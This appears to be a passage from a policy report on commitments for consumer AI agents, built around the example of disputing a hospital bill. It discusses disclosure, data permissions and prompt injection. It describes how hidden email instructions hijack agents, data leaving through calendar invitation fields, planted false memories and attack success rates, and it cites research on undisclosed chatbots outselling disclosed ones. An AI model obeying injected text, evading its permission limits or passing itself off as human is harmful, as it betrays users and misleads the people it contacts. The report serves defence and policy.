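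In the second case, the patient's agent negotiates with the hospital's agent. Article 50(1) doesn't cover exchanges between machines whose output no person is meant to see. But this negotiation ends with an offer to the patient, and the European Commission wants agents to identify themselves to their users when they rely on other agents' output. The patient could reasonably want to know that no human at the hospital has approved the $1,400 settlement. The agents also need to recognise each other and the parties they represent, and machine-readable identification suits that purpose better than a sentence in an email. A clerk may read the correspondence later, so the label should stay on each message even if software processes it first.

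If the clerk at the billing office transfers the call to a supervisor, the agent has to introduce itself again. Under the Commission's guidelines, every new person who interacts with the system is entitled to notice at their first interaction. A distinctive tone can help people recognise an AI but isn't enough alone. An adequate opening might be: "This is an AI system calling for Maria Lopez about her bill. I can discuss the charges, but she has to approve any settlement." This takes about ten seconds to say, and the agent can then give a number for reaching Lopez.

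### What disclosure costs the person who discloses

That ten-second introduction might put the patient at a disadvantage. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial company received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers became curt and judged the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent. Purchases fell less when the chatbot identified itself later, and among customers with experience of AI.

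*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) found a similar effect on cooperation. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Some played against a person and others against a bot, and the researchers told some the truth about their opponent and misled others. Bots that people took for humans were better than real humans at getting them to cooperate. That advantage disappeared once people knew they faced a bot, and further rounds with a cooperative bot didn't restore it.

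Both experiments predate today's agents, and people have had years to get used to AI since, but more recent evidence on trust is consistent with their results. In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann (2025, *The transparency dilemma*) found that people and organisations that admitted using AI in their work were trusted less than those that kept quiet. The loss of trust was greater when someone else exposed them. Staying silent may therefore be the better choice for a single call that nobody will investigate, but it's riskier for a patient who will deal with the same hospital for years.

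None of these experiments tested an agent dealing with a company's staff on a consumer's behalf, so the size of the patient's disadvantage is unknown. The clerk might hang up, or might welcome a caller who has the account number ready. But the direction of the results makes a good case for a joint commitment. A developer whose agent identifies itself could lose customers to a rival whose agent passes for human, unless every developer makes the same promise. The patient could still fare worse than someone who makes the call themselves, which matters most to people who use an agent because they find phone calls difficult. Hospitals and other deployers could help by promising to deal with agents that identify themselves and can show their authority to act.

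People stop reading notices that appear everywhere, an effect that the European Commission calls "banner blindness". It considers one prominent notice before the first interaction enough in most cases, with reminders in riskier settings such as health advice, insurance and complaints. According to Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, New York, Washington and Connecticut require companion chatbots, which simulate a lasting relationship, to repeat the notice every three hours of continued use, though New York never requires it more than once a day. For an agent, it makes more sense to tie reminders to events, such as a payment or a new person joining the call, than to fixed intervals. The content matters too, because a clerk who hears "this call uses AI" forty times a day will soon ignore it but will still listen for the patient's name, which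 the job requires.

### The three tests

Mohanty's "clear notice" leaves open what the notice contains and when it comes. A company could instead promise that its agent will tell everyone it contacts that it is an AI before raising any other matter, name its user before discussing an account or making an agreement, and never claim to be human. An insurer could promise to tell claimants before an agent influences a decision on their claim, and to let them ask a human to review a refusal.

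Existing technology is good enough for most of this. The software around the model can add a standard label to every outgoing email and play a standard sentence at the start of every call, so the notice doesn't depend on what the model generates. Web forms and chat windows are harder, because the agent may not know whether a person will read what it enters. An agent could also bypass the label by accident, like the one that passed on a message by editing a calendar invitation. The promise never to claim to be human depends on the model's answers, which a developer can test extensively but can't guarantee.

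Outsiders can check without the company's help whether an agent identifies itself to the people it contacts. A journalist or consumer group can buy the product, tell the agent to call a phone they own, and listen. They can ask whether it is human, and transfer the call to a colleague to see whether it identifies itself again. The insurer's promise is much harder to check, because a patient who receives an ordinary refusal letter can't tell whether an agent had any part in the decision. An outsider would need access to the insurer's records.

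## Who decides what data and tools an agent can use?

Before the patient's agent can contact the hospital, it needs a way into the patient's email, insurance portal and bank account. Mohanty's privacy area would let users control this access, and also whether their personal data trains an agent. But "user control" covers four separate decisions, and a company could offer some of them while keeping the rest for itself:

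- which data the agent can read, such as emails from the hospital
- which tools it can operate, such as the bank's payment form
- what it remembers after a task, such as the patient's policy number
- whether the developer can train models on any of this

A patient might let the agent read a bank statement to check an earlier payment, but not want it to remember the pharmacy bills on the same page. They might be glad it remembers their insurer, but still refuse to let anyone train a model on their letters. The privacy area doesn't mention memory, so a company could adopt it and let its agent remember everything.

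Some of these decisions are easier to reverse than others. Withdrawing access to a mailbox takes a minute, and a company can delete a stored memory. But once a model has trained on the patient's letters, its developer cannot reliably remove their influence without training the model again. A company should therefore ask about training before the agent reads anything.

### How permissions work

When the patient connects the agent to their email, the email service typically shows a page listing what the agent could do there. If the patient agrees to reading but not to sending, the service will reject any request to send, whatever text the model generates. Instructing the agent not to send email is a much weaker safeguard, because the model may fail to follow the instruction. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to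 tools. Mohanty credits MCP with standardising how access permissions work.

The agent product can add its own settings. An employee of a leading AI developer told Mohanty that users need simple choices such as "Allow once, Always allow, Always Deny". With "Allow once", the agent has to ask again before the next use. The other two choices allow or block a tool from then on without asking again.

None of the three suits the hospital bill well. The dispute may take six weeks, and "allow once" would interrupt the patient every time the agent checked for a reply. "Always allow" would leave the agent in the mailbox for years. The patient needs access that expires, for example when the hospital confirms that the balance is zero, or after 60 days if it never does. Android has done something similar since 2020, withdrawing permissions from apps that go unused for months. The Chinese law firm Han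 Kun (汉坤) recommends short-lived credentials and limits on the number of requests for high-risk connections to robots, and both would work for a bank account.

Default permissions matter a lot because many users will never change them. Mohanty wants restricted access to be the default, with users opting in to sensitive permissions. He admits that this conflicts with people's reason for using agents, which is to hand over work, and that the more they trust an agent, the less they will want to manage its permissions. Asking users for permission more often doesn't solve the problem. In its March 2026 reply to questions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Anthropic (2026) warned of "consent fatigue", in which users click through prompts without reading them.

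### Least privilege for a hospital bill

Least privilege is the security rule that a system gets only the permissions its current task needs. Anthropic applies the rule both to which tools an agent gets and to what it can do with each one. For example, an agent that reads email may need access to only some messages, and an agent that makes payments may need to pay only certain recipients. For the $1,800 bill, the rule would apply roughly as follows.

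| Access | Broad permission | Enough for this task | When it should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading email | The whole mailbox | Messages from the billing office and the insurer | When the dispute closes |
| Sending email | Any message to anyone | Messages to the billing office | When the dispute closes |
| Insurance portal | Everything the patient can do after logging in | Reading the policy and the claims for this hospital visit | When the dispute closes |
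| Bank records | Every account and its full history | A search for earlier payments to this hospital | After the search |
| Payments | Transfers to anyone | One payment to the hospital, up to $1,800 | After the payment |
| Memory | Everything the agent has read | Notes on this case | When the dispute closes, apart from notes the patient keeps |
| Training | All of the above | None | Not applicable |

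Narrow permissions limit the damage from an honest mistake. They also limit the damage from prompt injection, because an instruction hidden in an email can only misuse access the agent already has. An agent that can pay only the hospital can still overpay it, but it can't send the money to a thief.

Companies can't always offer permissions this narrow. Anthropic says current protocols support them unevenly. An email service may not let the patient share messages from one sender without sharing the whole mailbox. The firm that runs the agent could fetch the mail itself and pass only the relevant messages to the model. This protects the patient from the model's mistakes, but the firm still has access to the whole mailbox and should disclose that in its promise.

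It's also hard to know in advance what a task will need. The hospital may have passed the bill to a collection company whose emails the filter misses. The agent should then ask for access to one more sender. This is less convenient than starting with the whole mailbox, but the patient learns something useful about their bill from the request.

Permissions can become too broad after the patient has granted them. Anthropic points out that the operator of a tool on a remote server can change what the tool does at any time, and the agent has no way to tell. Anthropic reviews the tools in its own directory but lets users connect others, which it advises them to try in an isolated environment first. 汉坤 advises companies to reassess permissions whenever a plug-in changes substantially. Delegation causes a similar problem. If the patient's agent passes the bill to a second agent that specialises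 in billing codes, no settled rule determines which permissions the second agent inherits. A cautious developer could promise that the second agent would receive only the bill.

### Why a list of permitted tools is not enough

Even a well-chosen list of tools doesn't fully determine what an agent can do. In Anthropic's calendar invitation case, the user had ruled out email, but the agent could still send someone a message by putting it in the description field of an invitation. Many ordinary tools have a similar field. The patient's agent could write to the hospital through the insurer's complaint form or the reference line of a bank transfer.

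Limits on what an agent can read have the same weakness. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that has no access to a company's personnel system but works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage, all of which it is allowed to read. Similarly, an agent without access to the patient's medical records could infer a diagnosis from billing codes and pharmacy payments.

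A promise of "no unauthorised access" would not cover these cases. Anthropic argues that the standard US definition of a cybersecurity incident doesn't fit them either, because it concerns events "without lawful authority" and the user had granted the access. In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the AI search company Perplexity's reply to NIST, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that agents upset old assumptions about where a system's authority ends.

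A company could instead promise to limit where information goes, for example by having the agent send the patient's details only to the hospital and the insurer. Software can enforce much of this by controlling outgoing traffic, which Anthropic calls the choke point for data leaving a system. The software would also have to block calendar invitations to anyone else, since these can carry data out. It is harder to stop the agent from drawing inferences from data it can see. The surest protection is to withhold data the agent doesn't need, which is another reason to let it search for payments to one hospital rather than give it a year of bank statements.

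### When the agent can see the whole screen

Some agents operate a computer much as a person does. The software around the model sends it pictures of the screen, and the model responds with clicks and typing. This lets an agent use a hospital website that offers no other way to connect, but it also gets around the permissions described so far. The patient may have limited the agent to emails from the billing office, yet if the inbox is open in a browser, the picture shows every sender and subject line on the screen. It may also show a message from a friend that pops up in the corner.

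Encryption protects a message as it travels between two devices, but the recipient's screen has to show it in readable form, so an agent that can record the screen can read it. Mohanty reports the concern that such an agent could make an encrypted messaging service pointless, or use a contact list that its user never agreed to share.

The messaging service Signal has been among the most prominent critics of giving agents broad access. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, argued in March 2025 that an agent able to book concert tickets and tell the user's friends would need access to the user's browser, credit card, calendar and messages, with something close to full control of the device. Two months later Signal changed its Windows app so that screenshots of it come out blank. It was responding to Recall, a Microsoft feature that regularly saves pictures of the screen, but the change affects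 any software that takes pictures in the same way. Signal acknowledged that the change can also interfere with the screen readers that blind people use.

Developers reply that narrow access makes agents much less useful. Researchers at leading labs told Mohanty that existing consent methods don't suit tasks with many steps, and that agents work best with wide access and little friction. Anthropic argues more cautiously that a company can tightly restrict an agent that does one job, but that a general-purpose agent needs broader access and must rely more on other safeguards. Anthropic first released its own browser agent to about a thousand subscribers because the open web is an unusually hostile environment.

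The developers are right that nobody can list in advance every app a general assistant will need. That justifies letting an agent use any app when a task calls for it, but not letting it see all of them all the time. A developer could run the hospital task in a separate browser window, signed in only to the hospital and the insurer, and take screenshots of that window alone, so the patient's other messages would never appear in them. This takes more engineering than capturing the whole screen, and the patient has to sign in again, but the added privacy seems worth it.

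On phones, the company that controls the operating system largely decides which apps can read the screen. The November convention in China could therefore be important, because its drafters include the phone makers Huawei, Honor, OPPO and Xiaomi, according to 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026). The published accounts of the convention mention agents that exceed their authority, but not screen access.

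### What the agent remembers, and what trains the model

If an agent has memory, the patient doesn't have to explain their insurance plan every time. Mohanty proposes that users should be able to see what an agent has retained, understand how it affects the agent's behaviour, and delete particular memories. A company could easily display a list of stored facts. To show how those facts affect behaviour, it could record which memories the software supplied to the model before each action. The patient could then see, for example, that the model received an old note before it made a payment.

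A promise to delete data should cover the agent's summaries and conclusions as well as the original text. If the agent reads an overdraft notice and stores the conclusion that the patient is short of money, deleting the notice leaves that conclusion in place, and the agent may keep choosing payment plans over disputes.

Anthropic explains that an agent may also save a mistaken inference or an outdated fact to memory and treat it as settled. An attacker can exploit this by planting false information, such as a new account number for the hospital, in a document that the agent reads during routine work. The agent may then pay that account months after the document passed its security checks. Keeping each task's memory separate limits the damage, and labeling each memory with its source and date would help the patient find the false one.

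Companies often reassure customers that they don't store data, but this assurance doesn't cover access or training. 汉坤 notes that a supplier that stores nothing may still handle images, prompts and tool results as they pass through its systems. It adds that under Chinese law, a model company that trains its own general model on customers' inputs may be independently responsible for that use, even if it otherwise only follows the customer's instructions. Training on an agent's work can also affect people who never chose the agent. For example, the patient can't consent for the clerk, whose emails are part of the patient's correspondence.

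### What data-protection law already requires

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes, to limit it to what those purposes need, and to apply that limit by default. It gives health data extra protection. The patient is exempt as a private individual, but the company that runs the agent generally isn't. A European company that promised least privilege for personal data would therefore mostly be promising to do what the law already requires, although the law doesn't specify how much of a mailbox an agent needs to contest a bill.

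These rules are hard to apply to agents, because a company has to specify its purposes in advance, while a general assistant finds out what it needs as it works. *Agentic AI* (2025), by CIPL, a think tank funded partly by more than 85 companies, lists purpose limits and data minimisation among the compliance challenges. It also describes a partial solution from Salesforce, which encourages businesses to have their agents notify people at the moment the agents collect additional personal data. The patient's agent could do this when it found that it needed the collection company's emails.

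China's Personal Information Protection Law has similar rules on purpose and necessity. The law firm Han Kun (汉坤) wants companies to apply them to individual data fields. For example, diagnosing a fault in a robot usually requires the model number, an error code and the time. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes security guidelines that the Chinese standards committee TC260 issued on 1 July 2026. They cover the whole life of an agent, from assessment to shutdown. A month later, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner adapted them into a checklist, which advises defining the purposes for which an agent will collect and process personal data and explaining the agent's role in privacy notices (PCPD, 2026).

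The United States has no general federal law of this kind. Its health-privacy law, HIPAA, binds the hospital and the insurer, but generally not a company whose agent the patient chose independently. The same bill can therefore lose most of its federal privacy protection when the patient gives it to the agent. A voluntary promise by the company could narrow this gap.

### The Chinese pact of July 2026

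The Internet Society of China released the first industry pact on agents and personal information on 13 July 2026. TechNode reported that the pact aims to standardise how agents collect, process and use personal data, and that its first 31 signatories include Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcengine (the cloud business of TikTok's owner, ByteDance). Officials from the industry ministry and the market regulator attended the launch, according to 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026).

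The published terms are brief. According to 雷峰网's summary, the signatories will set up risk controls at every important stage of handling data, including collection, storage and processing. One signatory, the internet company LianShang, said it would build a system to manage personal information throughout an agent's lifecycle. These accounts do not specify default settings, time limits on access, or rules on memory and training. They also do not cover how the pact applies to screen access. This matters because Baidu (2026) launched a phone edition of DuMate, an agent that reads screens and operates other software, two months before it signed the pact.

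No audit, penalty or progress report appears to have followed by mid-November. The November convention covered the subject again, but other organisations arranged it and did not present it as a follow-up. The most specific account of access controls came from one signatory, Tencent. 崔 (2026), in *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约*, quotes a vice-president, Zhu Dianjun, as saying that the company limits each agent's permissions, automatically blocks high-risk operations and logs all access to data. An auditor could check all three controls, but Tencent was describing its own practice, and neither pact is known to require them.

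### Taking memory and settings to another provider

After a year, the patient's agent has a record of their insurance, their past disputes and how they prefer to handle disputes. A rival's agent would start with nothing. Mohanty argues that this creates lock-in, and that users should have both the tools and the legal right to export the context an agent has accumulated. The GDPR already lets people get a machine-readable copy of data they provided to a company, if the company processes it under a contract or with their consent. European regulators read this to include records of what a person did, but not conclusions the company drew about them. The patient could probably take their letters and payment history, but perhaps not the agent's note that they prefer to settle quickly.

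Common standards help with only part of switching agents. Because MCP is open, a new agent can connect to the same services as the old one, and Anthropic, which developed it, argues that this makes AI companies compete on quality and safety instead of exclusive connections. But MCP doesn't transfer what the old agent remembered. None of the seven parts of China's national standards on connecting agents, released in July 2026, is about moving a user's memory either. The parts, listed in 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】智能體互聯國家標準應用推進，首批智能體身份碼完成發放* (2026), cover matters such as identity codes, discovery and tool use.

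Portability creates security risks. An export file would contain the patient's medical, insurance and financial history, and a thief who tricked the patient into requesting it would get all of it. A false memory, such as the planted account number, would also transfer to the new provider, which would never have seen the email it came from.

These risks call for care with exports but don't justify refusing them. A provider could check the patient's identity, wait a day before releasing the file, and stop the agent from starting an export itself. The new provider could show the patient each memory before importing it. It should also ask for every permission again, because a patient who let one company access a bank account has not agreed to let another do so.

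### How a promise on access would fare

A promise that "you control your data" is too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has broken it. A precise promise would set separate terms for what the agent can access, how long access lasts, what the agent remembers and whether the developer can train on the data. The agent would start with no access and request each account separately, stating what it will read and what it can change. Access would end when the task does, or after 60 days at most. The user could see, delete and export what the agent remembers, including any conclusions it has drawn. The developer would not train on any of this data unless the user opts in.

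Companies can keep most of these commitments with present technology. Restricted default permissions, expiry dates on access and opt-ins for training on user data need only ordinary software, but narrow permissions depend on what the email service or bank offers. A company that lets its agent see the whole screen can't honestly promise to limit what the agent reads, so it should either promise to give the agent a separate window or admit that no limit applies. No company can promise that an agent will never find an unexpected use for a permitted tool.

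An outsider can check part of the promise. A consumer group can install the product, note which permissions it has at the start, and check after 60 days whether they have lapsed. It can also tell the agent an invented fact, delete it and see whether the agent still uses it. But the group can't see copies on the company's servers or tell whether the developer trained on the data. A tester could plant an unusual phrase and look for it in the next model, but a model trained on the phrase may never repeat it. Only someone with access to the developer's training records could confirm that the data wasn't used for training.

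## What can a company promise about prompt injection?

Narrow permissions limit the damage a hijacked agent can do, but they don't prevent hijacking. Prompt injection can reach the patient's agent through anything it reads, and an agent that handles email has to read messages from strangers. How much a company can honestly promise in Mohanty's security area depends on why such attacks work.

### Instructions and data in one stream

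Suppose the agent opens the inbox to look for the hospital's reply and finds three new emails: one from the billing office, a pharmacy newsletter and one from a stranger. The software around the model joins the developer's standing instructions, the patient's request and the three emails into a single text. The model processes this text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and generates the tokens likely to come next.

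If the stranger's email asks the agent to forward the patient's insurance policy, the model receives that instruction in the same form as the patient's own request. The model will usually treat it as part of an email, but occasionally it will generate a request to forward the policy. If the agent has permission to write to anyone, the software will then send the policy. The stranger needs only the patient's email address to try this. The developer can label the emails as untrusted, which helps, but the model receives the label as text along with everything else.

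David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in its December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be fully fixable in the way that SQL injection is. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the website's database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. They can't enforce the same separation in a language model, because it takes in instructions and other text alike as tokens and predicts the next one.

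*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker with access to an inbox this way could try to leak private information, send messages in the user's name, or delete or hide messages. The patient could miss the hospital's final notice if the attacker deleted or hid it.

The patient might never find out. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no hint of it in its final message to the user. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and every model failed sometimes. Most agents keep a log of what they did, but the logs are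 too long and complicated for most users to check.

### What each defence can guarantee

The first line of defence is training. Developers show the model many examples of attacks and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to generate these examples. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the share of indirect attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 99.79% for Astra. (An indirect attack arrives in material the agent reads, while a direct one comes from the user.)

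Training only slightly reduces an agent's usefulness, since the agent can still attempt any task, though it may ignore a reasonable request in an email, such as the hospital asking for a claim number. The main drawback is that training makes attacks less likely to succeed but can't rule them out. Companies also can't rely on models becoming safer as they become more capable. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's score on a hard science exam and its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on the exam, but attacks on Gemini succeeded 8.5% of the time and attacks on Kimi 4.8%.

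A company can also add a filter, which is a separate program (often another AI model) that checks what the agent reads for signs of an attack, or checks what the agent is about to do. An attacker then has to fool both the model and the filter. This is harder but still possible, especially if the filter looks for a list of suspicious phrases, because an attack can be reworded in endless ways. According to Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, new safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser from 8.0% to 1.4%. Filters also raise false alarms. If a filter blocked a genuine demand for payment from the hospital, the patient could be charged a late fee.

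Neither method guarantees anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think guarantees have to come from the design of the whole system, on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs, of which four show the range of choices for the hospital bill:

- **Action selector.** The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. Text in emails can't affect it at all, but the agent can't read the hospital's reply either.
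- **Plan, then execute.** The agent writes its list of steps before it opens any email. The stranger's message can't add a step, but it can still affect what the agent writes to the hospital.
- **Two models.** One model has the tools but never sees the emails. The other reads the emails but has no tools, and returns only something harmless, such as an amount that ordinary software has checked is a number.
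- **Code, then execute.** The model writes a short program that calls the tools and hands any untrusted text to a second model without tools. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich described in 2025, works this way.

These designs leave the stranger with much weaker options. With two models, a false email could still make the agent record the wrong balance, but it could also mislead a human assistant. Free text is a greater danger, because if the model that reads the emails also drafts the reply to the hospital, an attacker could get it to include private details, and the model with the tools would send the draft unread. The company can limit this risk by keeping the patient's other records away from the model that drafts replies.

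How much usefulness an agent loses depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant loses little, because what it does next should rarely depend on instructions in somebody else's email. The hospital bill is harder. If the billing office replies that a collection company now owns the debt, the agent's plan may have no step for contacting that company, so it would have to stop and ask the patient. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees.

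Two simpler rules offer some of the same protection. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, limits an agent working without supervision to two of three things in a session: reading untrusted material, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. The patient's agent needs all three, so under Meta's rule a person should supervise it. The second rule, which David C passes on from an online exchange between two programmers, is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading the stranger's email would then have no more access to the patient's bank account than the stranger does.

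Microsoft has developed a system called FIDES, which, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, controls how information flows through an agent so as to rule out indirect injection by design. Asking the user to confirm each action can also help, though consent fatigue limits how much.

### Why a rate needs a number of attempts

Suppose a developer reports that attacks on its agent succeed 1% of the time. An attacker who fails can send another email for almost nothing. If the attempts are independent, the earlier formula for errors over many steps gives a 14% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, and a 63% chance for 100 attempts. The developer could therefore describe its agent as 99% resistant even though someone who sent the patient 100 malicious emails would probably succeed.

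Real attempts aren't fully independent. In a Gray Swan test from November 2025, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula predicts 38% within ten, which is fairly close, but 99% within a hundred. The gap is probably there because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so later attempts are mostly against the harder ones. A company therefore has to measure the success rate over many attempts, because the rate for one attempt isn't enough to calculate it.

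An attacker can also spread the attempts over many people. If ten thousand patients each receive one malicious email and 1% of such emails work, about a hundred agents will do what the attacker wants. This estimate holds even if the attempts aren't independent. Each patient's risk is small, but the attacker doesn't need access to any particular patient's bank account.

### What tests found in 2026

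The figures below come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. The Claude figures are as reported by VentureBeat and by Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's card. If a test allowed several attempts, the percentage is the chance that at least one succeeded.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Success rate | Source |
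|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, no safeguards | 1 | 7.03% | VentureBeat |
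| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark, in Anthropic's card | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark, in OpenAI's card | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |

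Models improved during the year. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the success rate of attacks within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and by more than two-thirds between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. But the setting matters as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but attacks usually succeeded within 200 attempts when it worked through a graphical interface, which is how an agent might have to use the hospital's website.

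Comparing figures from different tests can be badly misleading. Opus 4.8 looks much worse than the older Opus 4.6 in coding tests, but its tests may have been harder. Anthropic and OpenAI published different rates for the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on what both call Gray Swan's benchmark. They may have used different sets of attacks or different versions of the model. A customer who compared Sol in one company's card with a rival in the other's could be off by seven percentage points from this discrepancy alone.

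OpenAI's internal test and Gray Swan's also produce very different results for the same models. Astra's 99.79% resistance means that 0.21% of attacks succeed, which would give attackers about a 3% chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts. Gray Swan measured 8.5%. For Sol, the same calculation gives 44%, but Gray Swan measured only 27.0%, so no conversion between the two tests would work for both models. Results also depend on the type of attack. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that Sol had failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones. A company that advertised only the first figure would be accurate, but the figure would cover a type of attack the patient doesn't face.

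A measured failure rate of zero doesn't show that the true rate is zero either. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what an agent meets on the web, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. That limit doesn't apply to attacks that nobody has invented yet, because the test couldn't sample them.

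In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), none of 140 multi-step attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, although other studies had reported success rates from 13% to 98% on earlier models. The paper's likely explanation is that attacks written by hand resemble those the models learned to reject in training. It adds that attacks discovered by a machine might succeed more often, and it does not conclude that the newer models are safe.

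None of these rates measures how often agents get hijacked in ordinary use. Participants in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A stranger writing to the patient would have neither advantage. But participants couldn't continue the exchange after the agent responded, and a real attacker might.

### Can anyone remove the flaw?

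In the NCSC post, David C advises readers to treat prompt injection as a risk that remains after every defence, and to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" it. David C adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Anthropic likewise called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" in November 2025, and OpenAI acknowledged a month later that it may never be fully solved.

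The NCSC's reasoning still applies to Opus 5, although The Decoder's headline suggests that the advice could already be out of date, at least for browsers. That reasoning is based on how language models work, not on how often attacks succeed. The lower success rate is a real improvement and makes the agent safer to use for a $1,800 bill, but it doesn't create a boundary between the patient's request and the stranger's email. On the broader benchmark, the same model still failed in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts.

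A more hopeful reading is that the model doesn't have to be perfect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that a system can stay secure even when its model is vulnerable, and David C recommends ordinary, predictable software that restricts what the agent can do. Such software can block payments to anyone except the hospital, even though it can't make the model distinguish instructions from data.

### Promising an outcome

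Almost every agent on the market resists most prompt injection attacks, so almost any company could truthfully say "Our agent resists prompt injection." "Nobody can hijack our agent" is precise, but no company can keep that promise with present technology. An outsider could disprove it with a single successful attack but could never confirm it.

A narrower promise about outcomes is much better: "Nothing your agent reads can change whom it pays or raise the limit you set." The patient enters the hospital's account details and the $1,800 limit on a page that the model can't edit, and the payment software checks every transfer against them. The promise holds even if an attack completely fools the model. A consumer group could test it by setting up its own account, emailing the agent requests for payments elsewhere, and checking whether any money moves. The group can't test every possible email,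 but the company could also show an auditor the few lines of code that check the transfers.

With this promise, the agent could still pay the hospital too much, up to the limit, or reveal the patient's diagnosis in a message. A company should disclose these gaps, because customers may otherwise assume that a guarantee about payments covers everything the agent does.

### Promising a process

Mohanty's wording describes detection, mitigation and secure design as things for a company to do, but it needs more detail before anyone could tell whether the company had done them. "Secure by design" is especially vague. A company could make it specific by publishing a list of the agent's tools and stating, for each one, whether text from outsiders can influence the decision to use it or the content that goes into it. For the hospital bill, the list would show that outsiders can't choose who receives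 a payment but can influence its amount, and that they can affect an email's wording but not its address. A programmer could then judge whether the design was sensible.

The rest of the process could include:

- tests by attackers who adapt to the defences, before each release and whenever the agent gains a new tool
- logs of the agent's tool calls, with someone to investigate repeated failures, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to get it right
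- a public channel for reporting attacks, with an acknowledgement within three days
- a fix within 30 days, or the removal of the affected feature until there is one
- notice to any user whose data or money an attack reached

The deadlines here are only examples, but without some deadline it is hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise to patch flaws. Patching also works differently than in ordinary software, because training the model to reject one attack may leave it open to a reworded version. A lasting fix will therefore sometimes mean taking a permission away from the agent.

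Companies should also share the flaws they find. The few attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan competition also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, so a flaw that one developer discovers probably affects other developers' models too. The organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models and the full set to the British and American government institutes that test AI.

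A company can keep these promises today. Outsiders can check some of them, for instance by reporting a flaw and timing the response, but they can't judge whether the internal tests were any good. More seriously, a company could complete every step and still sell an agent that is easy to hijack.

### Promising to publish

A publication duty addresses that problem because the company promises to report how often attacks succeed without guaranteeing any particular rate. It would use the same method as its competitors and publish the figure even when it is embarrassing. If every developer does this, the patient can compare attack success rates instead of relying on each company's description of its own security.

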